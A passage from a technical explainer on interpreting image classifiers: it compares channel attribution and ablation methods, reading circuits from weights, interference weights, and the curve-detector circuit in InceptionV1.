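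In another case, four filters all responded to the buttons in a photograph of a remote control, but their relevance to the category "remote control" differed. The two filters for round buttons had positive relevance, the filter for keyboard keys had negative relevance and the fourth had none. On a photograph of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

In a user study with 25 people per method, participants had to decide whether a black border had influenced a classifier. With concept relevance propagation, they correctly identified 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of those where it had not. Grad-CAM came second, at 74.9% and 52.6%, and results with integrated gradients were close to chance. The comparison is uneven because participants who saw concept relevance propagation got example pictures for each channel, while the others got a single heat map. Integrated gradients was also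 applied to pixels, so its poor result is not evidence against using it to score channels.

### Three ways to ablate a channel

An ablation replaces a channel's activation and measures the change in the output directly, without relying on slopes. The result depends on the replacement.

Zero ablation sets the channel to 0 at every position and shows what the network would do if the channel detected nothing. 0 is an ordinary value for a channel that is often inactive. But a channel that responds at least a little to every photograph never outputs 0 everywhere, so zeroing it produces sums in later layers that did not occur in training.

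Mean ablation sets the channel to its average over a set of images, which shows how much the output depends on this image's departure from that average. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, prefer it because it keeps the average signal that the layer passes on. The average can also be unrealistic. If a floppy-ear channel is inactive on most photographs and strong on a few, its average is a weak activation, and setting the channel to that value at every position matches no real picture.

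Resampling ablation replaces a channel's activations with those it produces on another image. This shows what depends on the channel's response to the original image as opposed to the other one. The channel can produce all the substituted values, but their combination with the other channels' activations may be impossible, such as a cat's ears on a head that the other channels detect as a dog's. The result also varies with the second image, so a stable estimate requires averaging over many such images.

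None of these replacements removes the channel from the network. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) argue in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that ablation in general systematically shifts activations away from their normal distribution, and that an attribution can only predict the effect of that shift. A large drop in a logit may therefore mean that the channel carried evidence for the category, or that the replacement disrupted the later layers.

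All three kinds miss redundancy if the researcher ablates one channel at a time. The Shapley value handles it by considering the channel in the company of many different subsets of the others. Let V be a measure of performance, such as accuracy. Put the channels in a random order and let S be those that come before channel i. Then

φ(i) = average over random orders of V(S with i) − V(S)

where all channels outside the subset are ablated. The number of orders is far too large to go through, so Ghorbani and Zou sample them. Plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples to score the filters of SqueezeNet, a small network with 2,976 filters. They brought this below 10,000 for most filters by concentrating on those that might be among the most important, and saved roughly another factor of ten by skipping subsets so small that the network no longer works.

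They then scored all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, by their effect on overall accuracy. Ablating the top ten cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 cut it to 8%, while ablating 20 random filters made no difference. A handful of filters is clearly necessary to the network, but it is less clear what they do, since a filter that many later computations rely on would score highly whether or not it detects anything specific. Most of the subsets in the average are also missing a large part of the network and behave very differently from the whole.

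### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

Shah and colleagues keep most of the network intact and learn the scores from data. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), takes one picture and ablates a random 5% or 10% of the network's components by setting their weights to zero. It records the margin, which is the logit of the correct category minus the highest other logit. After repeating this tens of thousands of times with different random subsets, it fits a linear model:

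margin ≈ constant + sum of w_i over the components that remain

The coefficient w_i is the attribution of component i. It estimates how much the margin would fall if that component were ablated, averaged over random ablations of the other components.

They tested the scores by drawing new random subsets and comparing the predicted margins with the actual ones. The table gives the average correlation over test pictures, with the same share of components missing as in training.

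| Network | Components | Ablated subsets per picture | COAR | Ablating one at a time | Gradient estimate | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

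COAR scores much higher than the other methods in all three, but it had the advantage of training on the same kind of ablation that the test used. Its correlation of 0.65 on ResNet-50 also leaves more than half of the variation in that network's margins unexplained. When Shah and colleagues ablated 10% of the network's filters instead of 5%, the correlation fell to 0.48.

Conductance does surprisingly badly here, given its correlation of 0.79 on InceptionV1, but the two tests have little in common. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off one highly ranked channel at a time, while Shah and colleagues removed about 1,100 filters at random and predicted a margin, which also depends on a competing category. Conductance divides up the difference between a picture and a baseline image, and there is no strong reason those shares should predict the effect of removing many filters.

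COAR fits a linear model, which cannot represent the redundancy in the saturated pair. If the method ablated neither channel, a alone, b alone and both equally often, the outputs would be 1, 1, 1 and 0. The best linear fit would give each channel 0.5, as integrated gradients does, with a constant of 0.25. It would therefore predict 1.25 when both channels are present, though the true value is 1. The scores are worse when only 5% of components are ablated. Channel b is then still present in about 95% of the runs without a, so removing a lowers the average output by only 0.05, and each channel scores about 0.05. Ablating more components would reveal the redundancy but would also take the network further from its normal state.

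The scores are still useful for choosing what to ablate. Shah and colleagues removed three of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters and corrected its label for a picture of a ballpoint pen, which it had labelled a keyboard. Removing eight filters cut accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. In a ResNet-18 that they had trained to label pictures with a blue square as aeroplanes, removing 25 filters raised accuracy on pictures with the square from 37% to 84%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell only from 89% to 88%. These edits are stronger evidence than the correlations, because the chosen filters had specific effects on pictures that were not used to choose them.

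### Contributions and activations in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues used the fading version of integrated gradients to compare what channels detect with what they contribute. Scoring 16 layers on their 50,000 photographs took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, using ten steps per picture. A variant of activation times gradient took 1.3 hours.

At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations, and the concentration grew with depth. Much of what a layer detects in a photograph therefore has little effect on the category the network chooses. When Melander and colleagues averaged the channel values by class, the contributions varied along more independent directions than the activations did.

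They then tested whether contributions could be used to control the output. For each class, they took the learned pattern of contributions, or mode, that best matched it and selected the channels with the most weight in that mode. Ablating 2% of channels, chosen from the two modes closest to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, removing a class took fewer channels when the modes came from contributions than when they came from activations. The advantage of choosing channels this way rose sharply between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks.

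With only the selected channels kept, the network classified the target class accurately and failed on the other classes. This is weaker evidence than the ablations, because a network that labelled every picture "black widow" would get the same result. The ablations support the main claim that contributions identify the channels behind a class better than activations do.

The contrast was sharper in a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and has no convolutional channels. In some parts of the network, modes learned from activations matched the classes more closely than modes learned from contributions. But in the deeper half, ablating a class's activation modes in the main stream of patch features hurt performance on other classes more than on that class. Features whose activations correlate with a class may therefore reduce the network's output for it. Ablation was less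 specific overall than in ResNet-50. Melander and colleagues suspect that summing over patches, which they did in place of summing over positions, does not suit the way transformers compute.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What a score measures | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | Effect of a tiny change in the channel, extended in a straight line to zero | One forward and one backward pass | Zero for saturated channels |
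| Integrated gradients, conductance | The channel's share of the change in the logit between a baseline and the picture | Usually 10 to 300 gradient computations | Varies with the baseline and the path |
| Relevance propagation | The channel's share of the logit when each layer divides it in proportion to contributions | About one backward pass, plus one for each channel's heat map | The basic rule fails under saturation; equivalent networks can get different scores |
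| Ablating one channel | Change in the output when the channel takes a replacement value | One forward pass per channel | Misses redundant channels; can push the network outside its normal range |
| Shapley value | Average effect of adding the channel to random subsets of the others | Thousands of samples, even for a small network | Averages over badly damaged networks |
| COAR | Average effect of removing the channel while a few random others are missing | 50,000 to 200,000 ablated runs per picture | Nearly zero for redundant pairs; leaves out interactions |

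## Reading a circuit from the weights

Most attribution scores apply to a single image. If an image contains no wheels, a wheel channel gets a score of zero for "sports car", however strongly the network connects wheels with cars. That connection is in the weights, which are the same for every image. Weights can therefore describe what a network does in general, including on images nobody has tested. But they also cover combinations of activations that no image produces, and the weights alone don't show which ones these are.

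In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues compare studying artificial networks with neuroscience, where researchers are trying to map which neurons in a brain connect to which. Even a complete map would not show whether each connection excites or inhibits, or by how much. Researchers who study artificial networks have all of this information, but they had mostly published pictures of the first layer's weights, which connect directly to red, green and blue inputs and so make sense as small images. As far as Voss and colleagues knew, nobody before the circuits project had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. They saw three obstacles: the channels at both ends of a connection need labels, the interesting connection often runs through an intermediate layer, and there are far too many weights to look at.

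### From one channel to a labelled diagram

The method starts with one output channel. If we treat mixed3a as directly connected to the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, each output channel in that branch has a grid of 25 weights for each of the 256 channels of mixed3a, or 6,400 weights in total. The researcher keeps the few input channels with the largest weights and makes a feature visualization of each, and of the output channel. Each remaining grid then connects two labelled pictures, one of its input channel and one of the output channel.

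In this invented example, the grids are cut down to two positions. The output channel responds to cars, two of its inputs respond to windows, and two respond to wheels.

| Position | Window A | Window B | Wheel A | Wheel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Bottom | −0.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Each column is one grid. Windows excite the car channel at the top and inhibit it at the bottom, and wheels do the reverse, so the channel responds most to windows above wheels. Voss and colleagues print the grids side by side when there are several inputs, and arrange them in a table when there are two families of related channels, with one family along each edge.

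The same weights can also be read by row. At each position, the weights form a direction over the input channels, and one can optimise an image for that direction. Voss and colleagues did this for a car channel in InceptionV1, and the result showed windows above wheels. This method shows a whole channel in one picture, but it fails when a single position responds to several very different things.

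### Factoring the weights

Window A and Window B have the same pattern in the table, except that B's weights are half the size. Non-negative matrix factorization can exploit such repetition. The version used on activations requires a table without negative numbers, which would rule out inhibition. Voss and colleagues use a one-sided version:

W(p, c) ≈ Σ S(p, f) · C(f, c), with C(f, c) ≥ 0

Here p is a position in the grid, c is an input channel, and the sum runs over a small number of factors f. *C* gives how much of each input channel belongs to a factor, and cannot be negative. *S* gives the factor's effect at each position, and can have either sign. In the example, one factor contains Window A and Window B in the proportions 1 and 0.5, and its *S* values are 0.8 at the top and −0.4 at the bottom. The other contains the two wheel channels in the same proportions, and its *S* values are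 −0.6 at the top and 1.0 at the bottom. Multiplying these out gives all eight weights exactly, but with real weights the factors give only an approximation. Each factor is a direction, so it can have its own feature visualization.

Several output channels can share the same factors. For example, two factors explain much of the weights of six detectors in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other.

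Factoring is also useful before anyone has labelled a channel. If we reduce the input channels to three factors and show these as red, green and blue, each output channel's weights become a small colour image, and a whole layer fits on a page. Ludwig Schubert noticed in such images that the weights of the last convolutional layer formed horizontal stripes. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found the stripes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, which all pool over positions before their final weights. They found none in AlexNet, which does not pool this way.

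Petrov and colleagues then retrained networks to find the cause of the stripes. Rotating the training photographs by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical in a simplified network and in all three standard ones. Removing the final pooling eliminated the stripes in every network except VGG19. They suggest that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise destroy. The rotation result is strong evidence that the pattern comes from the photographs, but the VGG19 exception makes the role of pooling less certain.

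Factors have drawbacks for detailed work. A factor can mix unrelated channels. It also doesn't line up with the network's ReLUs, which act on one channel at a time. And if every output channel has its own factors, the results are hard to combine into an account of the whole network without converting them back into channels.

### Expanded weights

The 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b receives the output of mixed3a only through a bottleneck, a narrow layer of 32 channels. Following the steps above literally would mean labelling those channels, which often respond to several unrelated things because so much information has to fit into so few of them. Voss and colleagues find it more helpful to skip them by multiplying together the weights into and out of the bottleneck, as *Zoom In* does.

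Suppose the bottleneck channel m has the weight U(m, c) from input c, and the output channel k has the weight V(k, m) from m. The expanded weight from c to k is

E(k, c) = Σ V(k, m) · U(m, c)

where the sum runs over all the bottleneck channels. With convolutions, one does this for each offset and gets an ordinary spatial grid. The formula leaves out the ReLU between the two steps. The true gradient on a given picture is the same sum restricted to the bottleneck channels that are active on that picture, so an expanded weight is the gradient the network would have if they were all active. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes such weights as a poor approximation of the model's behaviour that still gives a reasonable intuition for influence: had the channels in between fired, this is how they would have affected the later ones.

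Voss and colleagues replace each non-linear operation with the closest linear one and use software to compute the gradient. They don't need to know where the program stores the weights, which is convenient with an unfamiliar model.

Skipping a bottleneck can make a circuit look tidier. The step from conv2d2 to mixed3a also has a bottleneck, and a 1 × 1 convolution followed by a 3 × 3 one closely resembles a one-sided factorization. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that the bottleneck may partly explain why the two texture factors are so clear. Similar factors appeared in networks without a bottleneck, so the architecture probably isn't the whole explanation.

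Expanded weights can also skip a full layer. Channel 208 of mixed3b, written mixed3b:208, responds to black and white in the centre of its patch. Its five strongest inputs from mixed3a all distinguish black and white from colour. This leaves open what they have in common, so Voss and colleagues expanded the weights one layer further back, to conv2d2, and factored the eighteen largest. Together, these showed that the channel responds to an absence of colour in the centre.

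Multiplying the weights along each path works well here because the products have the same sign. If colour inhibits a black-and-white detector with a weight of −1, and that detector excites mixed3b:208 with a weight of 0.8, the path contributes −0.8. The paths through other black-and-white detectors also contribute negative numbers, so adding them up makes the detectors' shared effect easier to see.

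Expansion over several layers often gives smooth shapes that resemble drawings of electron orbitals. Voss and colleagues say their example, from conv2d1 to mixed3b:268, is typical, but that it is not clear how to interpret it. Each expanded weight sums over many paths, which may explain some of the smoothness.

### Where the paths cancel

If the paths disagree, the sum can hide a strong connection. Let l be the amount of fine texture on the left of a patch and r the amount on the right, and let

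y = ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l)

If l is 3 and r is 1, the first term is 2, the second is 0, and y is 2. If we swap the sides, y is still 2. If l and r are equal, y is 0. So y is the absolute difference |l − r|, and it responds to any change in texture between the two sides, whichever side is finer.

Without the ReLUs, the expression becomes (l − r) + (r − l), which is 0 for every l and r. The expanded weight from l is 1 − 1 = 0, and the weight from r is also 0. A researcher who looked only at these weights would conclude that texture has no effect on y, even though y depends only on texture. The expanded weights are calculated as if both ReLUs were active at once, but no picture can produce that state because l − r and r − l can never both be positive.

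Voss and colleagues found the same cancellation in mixed3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries between objects. It gets strong excitation from mixed3a channels that detect fine texture on the left and smooth texture on the right, and also from channels that detect the reverse. The channel conv2d2:89 strongly affects both kinds. But fine texture on a given side excites one kind and inhibits the other, so the channel's effect largely cancels out in the expanded weights between conv2d2:89 and mixed3b:345. Basic factoring doesn't solve the problem, because it puts both kinds of channel into one factor.

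They suggest three remedies, which they left for a future article to discuss:

- Find the largest gradient that the earlier channel can have on the later one for any input. In the example, this is 1 for both l and r, because each raises y when it is the larger.
- Compute the gradient on a particular picture. If l is 3 and r is 1, the gradient is 1 for l and −1 for r.
- Compute the gradient on many pictures and factor the results. This would reveal two cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which add up to zero.

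The second remedy gives up the main advantage of weights, since its result holds for only one picture. The third recovers some of that advantage, but only for the kinds of picture in the sample. An easier safeguard is to keep positive and negative influences separate, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does. The connection from l to y would then appear as +1 and −1 instead of 0. The researcher still wouldn't know when each influence applies, but would know to investigate.

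### The long tail of small weights

A diagram of five or ten inputs to a mixed3b channel leaves out about 250 others. Their weights are smaller, but there are so many that looking at them all soon becomes impractical. Voss and colleagues did not know how much of a channel's behavior these weights account for. They thought it could be a lot, because some channels respond to several unrelated things and the less obvious responses may depend on small weights.

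Whether small contributions can be ignored depends partly on whether they have the same sign. Suppose ten inputs contribute 1 each to a channel and the other 246 contribute 0.1 each. If all the small contributions have the same sign, they add up to 24.6, more than twice the total from the large ones. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 1.6 in magnitude. The average size of the small contributions is the same in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to distinguish them.

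Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) note in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that earlier researchers removed roughly 90% of the weights of vision models, smallest first, without hurting accuracy. But those researchers retrained the networks afterwards, so the remaining weights could adjust. The pruning results show that a network can do without most of its weights, but not that the small weights had no effect in the original network.

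Voss and colleagues also hoped that networks trained to have few weights might avoid the problem, though they were unsure whether any conclusions would carry over to ordinary networks. Researchers have since trained language models whose weights are mostly zero. According to Turner and colleagues, this makes the circuits easier to interpret but reduces the model's capability. Drori replicated the set-up and found that the resulting small circuits could be unfaithful to what the model computes.

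### Interference weights

Large weights can mislead too. A network can store more features than it has channels by spreading each feature over several channels, which is called superposition. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that the weights between such features then have to share space as well. They use the term "interference weights" for some of the resulting connections, which serve no useful function.

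A small example shows how they arise. Suppose a network has to copy three features but must first squeeze them into two numbers. It can give each feature an arrow in the plane, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart, and recover a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow. Multiplying the two steps together gives the expanded weights from the original features to their copies:

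| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the copies are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a final ReLU turns the negative values into 0, so the output matches the input exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both active, their copies each come out as 0.5 instead of 1. This error matters little if the features rarely occur together, and accepting it gives the network room for a third feature. The −0.5 weights are only a side effect of fitting three features into a space with room for two, but someone who read the table as a circuit would conclude that the features are meant to inhibit each other.

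Olah and colleagues trained a larger version that stored 100 features in 20 numbers. To tell useful weights from interference, they estimated how much removing each weight would change the network's error. They also trained a second network from a different random starting point. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

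They then made the task harder, with 128 features, 16 numbers and a more complicated pattern of connections to learn. The useful weights and the interference weights now overlapped in size, as they seemed to in an earlier study of a language model. This overlap is a serious problem for a method that starts by picking the largest weights. They ask readers to treat all the results in the note with low confidence, like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

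Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was their "primary motivation" for studying attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others on one input, so it omits connections from features that were inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team had found many weights connecting features that were never active together across millions of tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes). These weights would clutter any general diagram but would never appear in a graph of a real example. However, each graph explains only one input, and Olah and colleagues still regard an account of the whole model as the more ambitious goal.

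### Measuring interference in a trained model

Turner and colleagues looked for interference in a language model small enough to examine in detail, with one layer and about 2.9 million weights. They described the model in terms of tokens, positions, output logits and 4,096 features, which they found by training a second network to imitate part of the layer. Writing out every connection between these units gave about 331 million weights. Like expanded weights, these connections are products of the model's own weights, but they never cross a ReLU, so the cancellation seen in mixed3b:345 cannot occur within a single weight.

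The study scores each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to a token's logit, it is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · p · (1 − p)

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the token is practically ruled out whenever the weight comes into play. With s = 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, over 200 times as much.

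For example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct weight from "IN" leads to the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing this weight would slightly improve the model, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked those weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell from the top and "E" came second. Size isn't always misleading, since the largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text were helpful and made sense.

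Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The full model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for random guessing. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it far more. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

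This did not leave a circuit that a person could read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Some of these results may be due to chance, but even the statistically clear cases made up tens of percent of the sample, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model. The study estimates that keeping 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, though this ignores what happens when many weights are removed together. That would still leave about 8 million weights, more than the original model has. Turner and colleagues suspect that they need a better set of features, and that a better way of ranking the weights would not help much.

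Both studies concern toy and language models, and neither measured interference weights in InceptionV1, but there is good reason to expect them there. The expanded weights between mixed3a and the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b outnumber the actual weights behind them by about seven to one. They therefore cannot all vary independently, and some are probably side effects, like the −0.5 weights above. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) offers some indirect support from image classifiers. It found that spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons reduced interference between features and improved accuracy, including in classifiers built on convolutional networks.

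## Curve detectors and the circuit that builds them

A circuit drawn from the largest weights can omit small weights that matter and include large ones that have no effect, so researchers need to check it against other evidence. The circuits programme did this most thoroughly for ten channels of mixed3b that respond to curves. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and his collaborators at OpenAI published a study of what these channels respond to. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, January 2021) explains how the network builds them.

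They hoped to settle the argument over whether channels have meanings at all by studying curves. Most researchers accept that the first layers of an image network detect edges, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. A short program can draw curves of any size and orientation. The layer mixed3b is close enough to the input that a researcher can trace every connection back to the pixels.

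### Four claims about the curve channels

It is easy to show that when a curve channel fires strongly, the picture reliably contains a curve. Cammarata's team wanted to defend four stronger claims, which they called causality, generality, purity and family. Causality means that the channel responds to the curve itself and not to something that tends to appear alongside curves. Generality means that it responds to curves of many sizes, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that it has no second, unrelated function. Family means that the ten curve channels together cover every orientation.

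The photographs that activate a channel most strongly aren't enough to establish what causes it to activate. For channel 379 of mixed3b, a curve channel, many of these photographs are of clocks, so someone who looked only at them might call it a clock detector. Feature visualization is better at isolating the cause. Whenever the team optimised an image for a curve channel, they got curves, even when they added a term that rewarded variety.

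The same images are evidence of purity, but only for strong responses, because a second function that produced only weak activations would never appear in them. The team looked for such a function in photographs.

### mixed3b:379 on photographs

Each activation of mixed3b:379 depends on a limited patch of the image, called its receptive field. Across the dataset's patches, the channel's pre-activation averages about −200 and is positive for only about 11% of them. Above zero, frequency falls exponentially as the value increases, so strong activations are very rare.

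The team sampled patches at every level of the pre-activation. Patches at the highest levels had curves like the one in the feature visualization. Weakly positive patches had imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly turned. Patches around zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs, but some had curves turned by about 45 degrees. The most negative patches had curves turned even further.

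Cammarata then labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing their activations. He had drawn a fixed number at random from each band of 100 units of activation. He sorted the patches into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated images. The labels separated well by activation, but many patches that activated the channel were not labelled as curves or imperfect curves.

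Drawing equally from each band makes strong activations look much more common than they are. When the team weighted the labels by how often each activation level occurs, the channel fired weakly or not at all on most of the patches labelled as curves. Labelling errors could produce many of these apparent misses. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 patches contain a clear curve and the channel responds strongly to both. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of the 890 inactive patches as curves, that adds about nine false curves, and the channel appears to miss nine curves out of eleven. For this reason the team did not publish a precision-recall curve, which would have included the share of all curves that the channel detects. The hand labels therefore provide little information about how many faint curves it misses.

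The team preferred to weight each patch by how strongly the channel fired. For a group of images g, such as curves, the group's share of the channel's expected value is

share(g) = Σ a · p(a) · P(g | a) / Σ a · p(a)

where a runs over the positive activations, p(a) is how often each occurs, and P(g | a) is the fraction of patches at that level with the label g. For example, if 890 of 1,000 patches give 0, 100 give 50 and 10 give 500, the ten strongest make up 1% of the patches but half of the total output. This is a reasonable measure, since later layers receive the activation itself, and it may even understate the strong cases because max pooling passes on only the largest value.

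By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output of mixed3b:379. This shows that the channel responds mainly to curves, but it is weaker support for purity, because nearly half of the output came from patches with other labels. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the channel misfire. Labelling errors are quite plausible, because after looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

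### Which earlier channels made it fire

To find out why a patch activated the channel, the team traced the response back to mixed3a, multiplying each activation by its weight to get its contribution. The number of mixed3b:379 suggests that it belongs to the 5 × 5 branch. If so, these contributions are only approximate, because that branch has an extra ReLU.

A table of contributions is hard to read, so they turned it into a picture. They took the absolute value of each contribution and optimised a new image to activate the mixed3a channels in those proportions. An invented example with three channels shows what survives:

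| Channel in mixed3a | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Strength in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve, same orientation | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Early curve, opposite orientation | 3 | −0.6 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Patch of colour | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The colour channel is the most active of the three but does not appear in the image, because mixed3b:379 does not respond to it. Both curves appear at nearly equal strength, although one excites mixed3b:379 and the other inhibits it.

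On many of the patches that Cammarata had not labelled as curves, these attribution images revealed subtle curves that he had missed. The team concluded that in such cases the channel seems to be a superhuman curve detector. The images are good evidence against the clock theory, since they show that curve-like features drove the response. They are weaker evidence that a patch contained a curve, because an attribution image shows what the active mixed3a channels usually respond to. If a parting in some fur set off an early curve detector, the image would still show a curve.

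Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, re-examined mixed3b:379 by totalling its positive and negative contributions separately for the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They measured contributions as activation times gradient in the preceding layer. The difference between the totals closely matched the channel's pre-activation, which supports using this simple attribution here. The patches that excited the channel most had curves of the expected orientation, those that inhibited it most had opposing curves, and patches of uniform colour had almost no contributions of either sign.

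Hamblin and colleagues also asked what the inhibition is for. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so an opposing curve that scores −500 has the same effect as one that scores −5. Negative weights matter when a picture also contains something that excites the channel. Some of the photographs they found had a matching curve in one place and an opposing curve in another, and the two contributions offset each other. In others, excitation and inhibition came from different channels at the same position, which was harder to interpret. They warn that superposition could also produce this pattern, because unrelated features stored in overlapping channels might excite the curve detector by accident, and other weights would then have to cancel the error.

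### Drawn curves and angles

Clear curves are rare in photographs, and photographs are not labeled with each curve's radius and orientation. The team therefore wrote a program to draw curves and varied both properties systematically. The drawings that most activated a curve channel had an orientation and curvature similar to its feature visualization, and raised its activation to up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. This seems to be the best evidence that curves themselves cause the channel to activate, because the drawings show curves without objects such as clock faces or wheels.

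The drawings also support the view that the channels respond to curves in general. The channels responded over a wide range of radii, and filling in the shapes or changing their colours made little difference. Tighter curves excited a channel over a wider range of orientations, as geometry would suggest. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so a 30-pixel arc turns by about 29 degrees at a radius of 60 pixels and about 86 degrees at a radius of 20. A tighter arc is therefore more likely to include a stretch that runs in the direction the channel responds to.

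A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the channels partly responded to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. So they might respond to any shape that has a part at a matching orientation. To test this, the team drew corners made of two straight lines. A channel responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the corner as a whole came closest to that curve. The team then rounded the corners in steps, and the maximum response increased with each step. A matching line is therefore enough for some response, but the channels respond more to a curve.

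Barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or curvature sometimes changed a detector's activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and found the same problem in edge detectors as early as conv2d1. They expected to find worse cases by changing individual pixels instead of just orientation and curvature. The broad pattern of responses is therefore general, but a curve's radius and orientation are not enough to predict how strongly a channel will respond to it.

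### Ten orientations, with gaps

To test the claim that the channels form a family, the team rotated natural images and recorded the responses of all ten channels. Each channel's response was bell-shaped around its preferred orientation. As a curve rotated out of one channel's range, that channel's activation fell and the next one's rose.

If the ten detectors were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, but there are two large gaps between the orientations at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Other channels, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill these gaps, so the family doesn't cover every orientation by itself. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors in the gaps.

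### From edges to curves

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over five layers. The earliest layers contain Gabor filters, small detectors for edges at particular angles. The network combines these into rough line detectors, then into better line detectors and early curve detectors. The channels of mixed3b combine the line and early curve detectors from the previous layer.

Some channels in conv2d2 already respond to curves. One kind responds to several small curves nested inside each other, and the team believed these help later detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. Another kind responds to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it. The ordinary curve detectors in mixed3a also respond, more weakly, to a curve turned by 180 degrees. The team called these weaker responses echoes, and they are gone in mixed3b.

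In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes a simple rule for the connections between early and late curve detectors. An early detector excites a later one if they have the same orientation and inhibits it if they have opposite orientations. The excitation runs along the tangent of the curve, which is the curve's direction at each point. For example, if the later channel responds to an arch, a detector for horizontal lines should excite it at the top of the arch, and detectors for steeper lines should excite it further down the sides.

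This rule could explain how the echoes disappear. Suppose that two early detectors face opposite ways, and each outputs 1 for its own curve and 0.3 for the opposite one. Let a later channel add the output of the first and subtract half the output of the second:

- For the first detector's curve, the sum is 1 − 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.85.
- For the opposite curve, the sum is 0.3 − 0.5 · 1 = −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

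The inhibition costs the later channel a little of its proper response and removes the echo completely.

The ten channels apply the rule at different angles. Olah points out that the weights rotate together with the detectors. If θ is the orientation of the later detector, φ is the orientation of the earlier one and r is the offset between them, this means that

W(r, φ, θ) ≈ w(r turned back by θ, φ − θ)

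so that a single pattern w produces the weights for all ten. The match can only be approximate, because a square grid of weights fits onto itself exactly only after a quarter turn. Even so, this kind of repetition makes the circuit far easier to understand. It has about 50,000 weights, and the rotational symmetry reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, to something like 1,000 numbers.

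A similar sequence exists in at least one quite different kind of network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a curve feature in a vision transformer back through simpler curves and lines to colour contrasts.

In mixed4a, channels that respond to curves are no longer clearly detectors of abstract curves. Channel 406 looks at first like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. Its dataset examples show the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the team thought it was better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. They acknowledged that this was a judgement call and used the channel as an example of how subjective labels can be.

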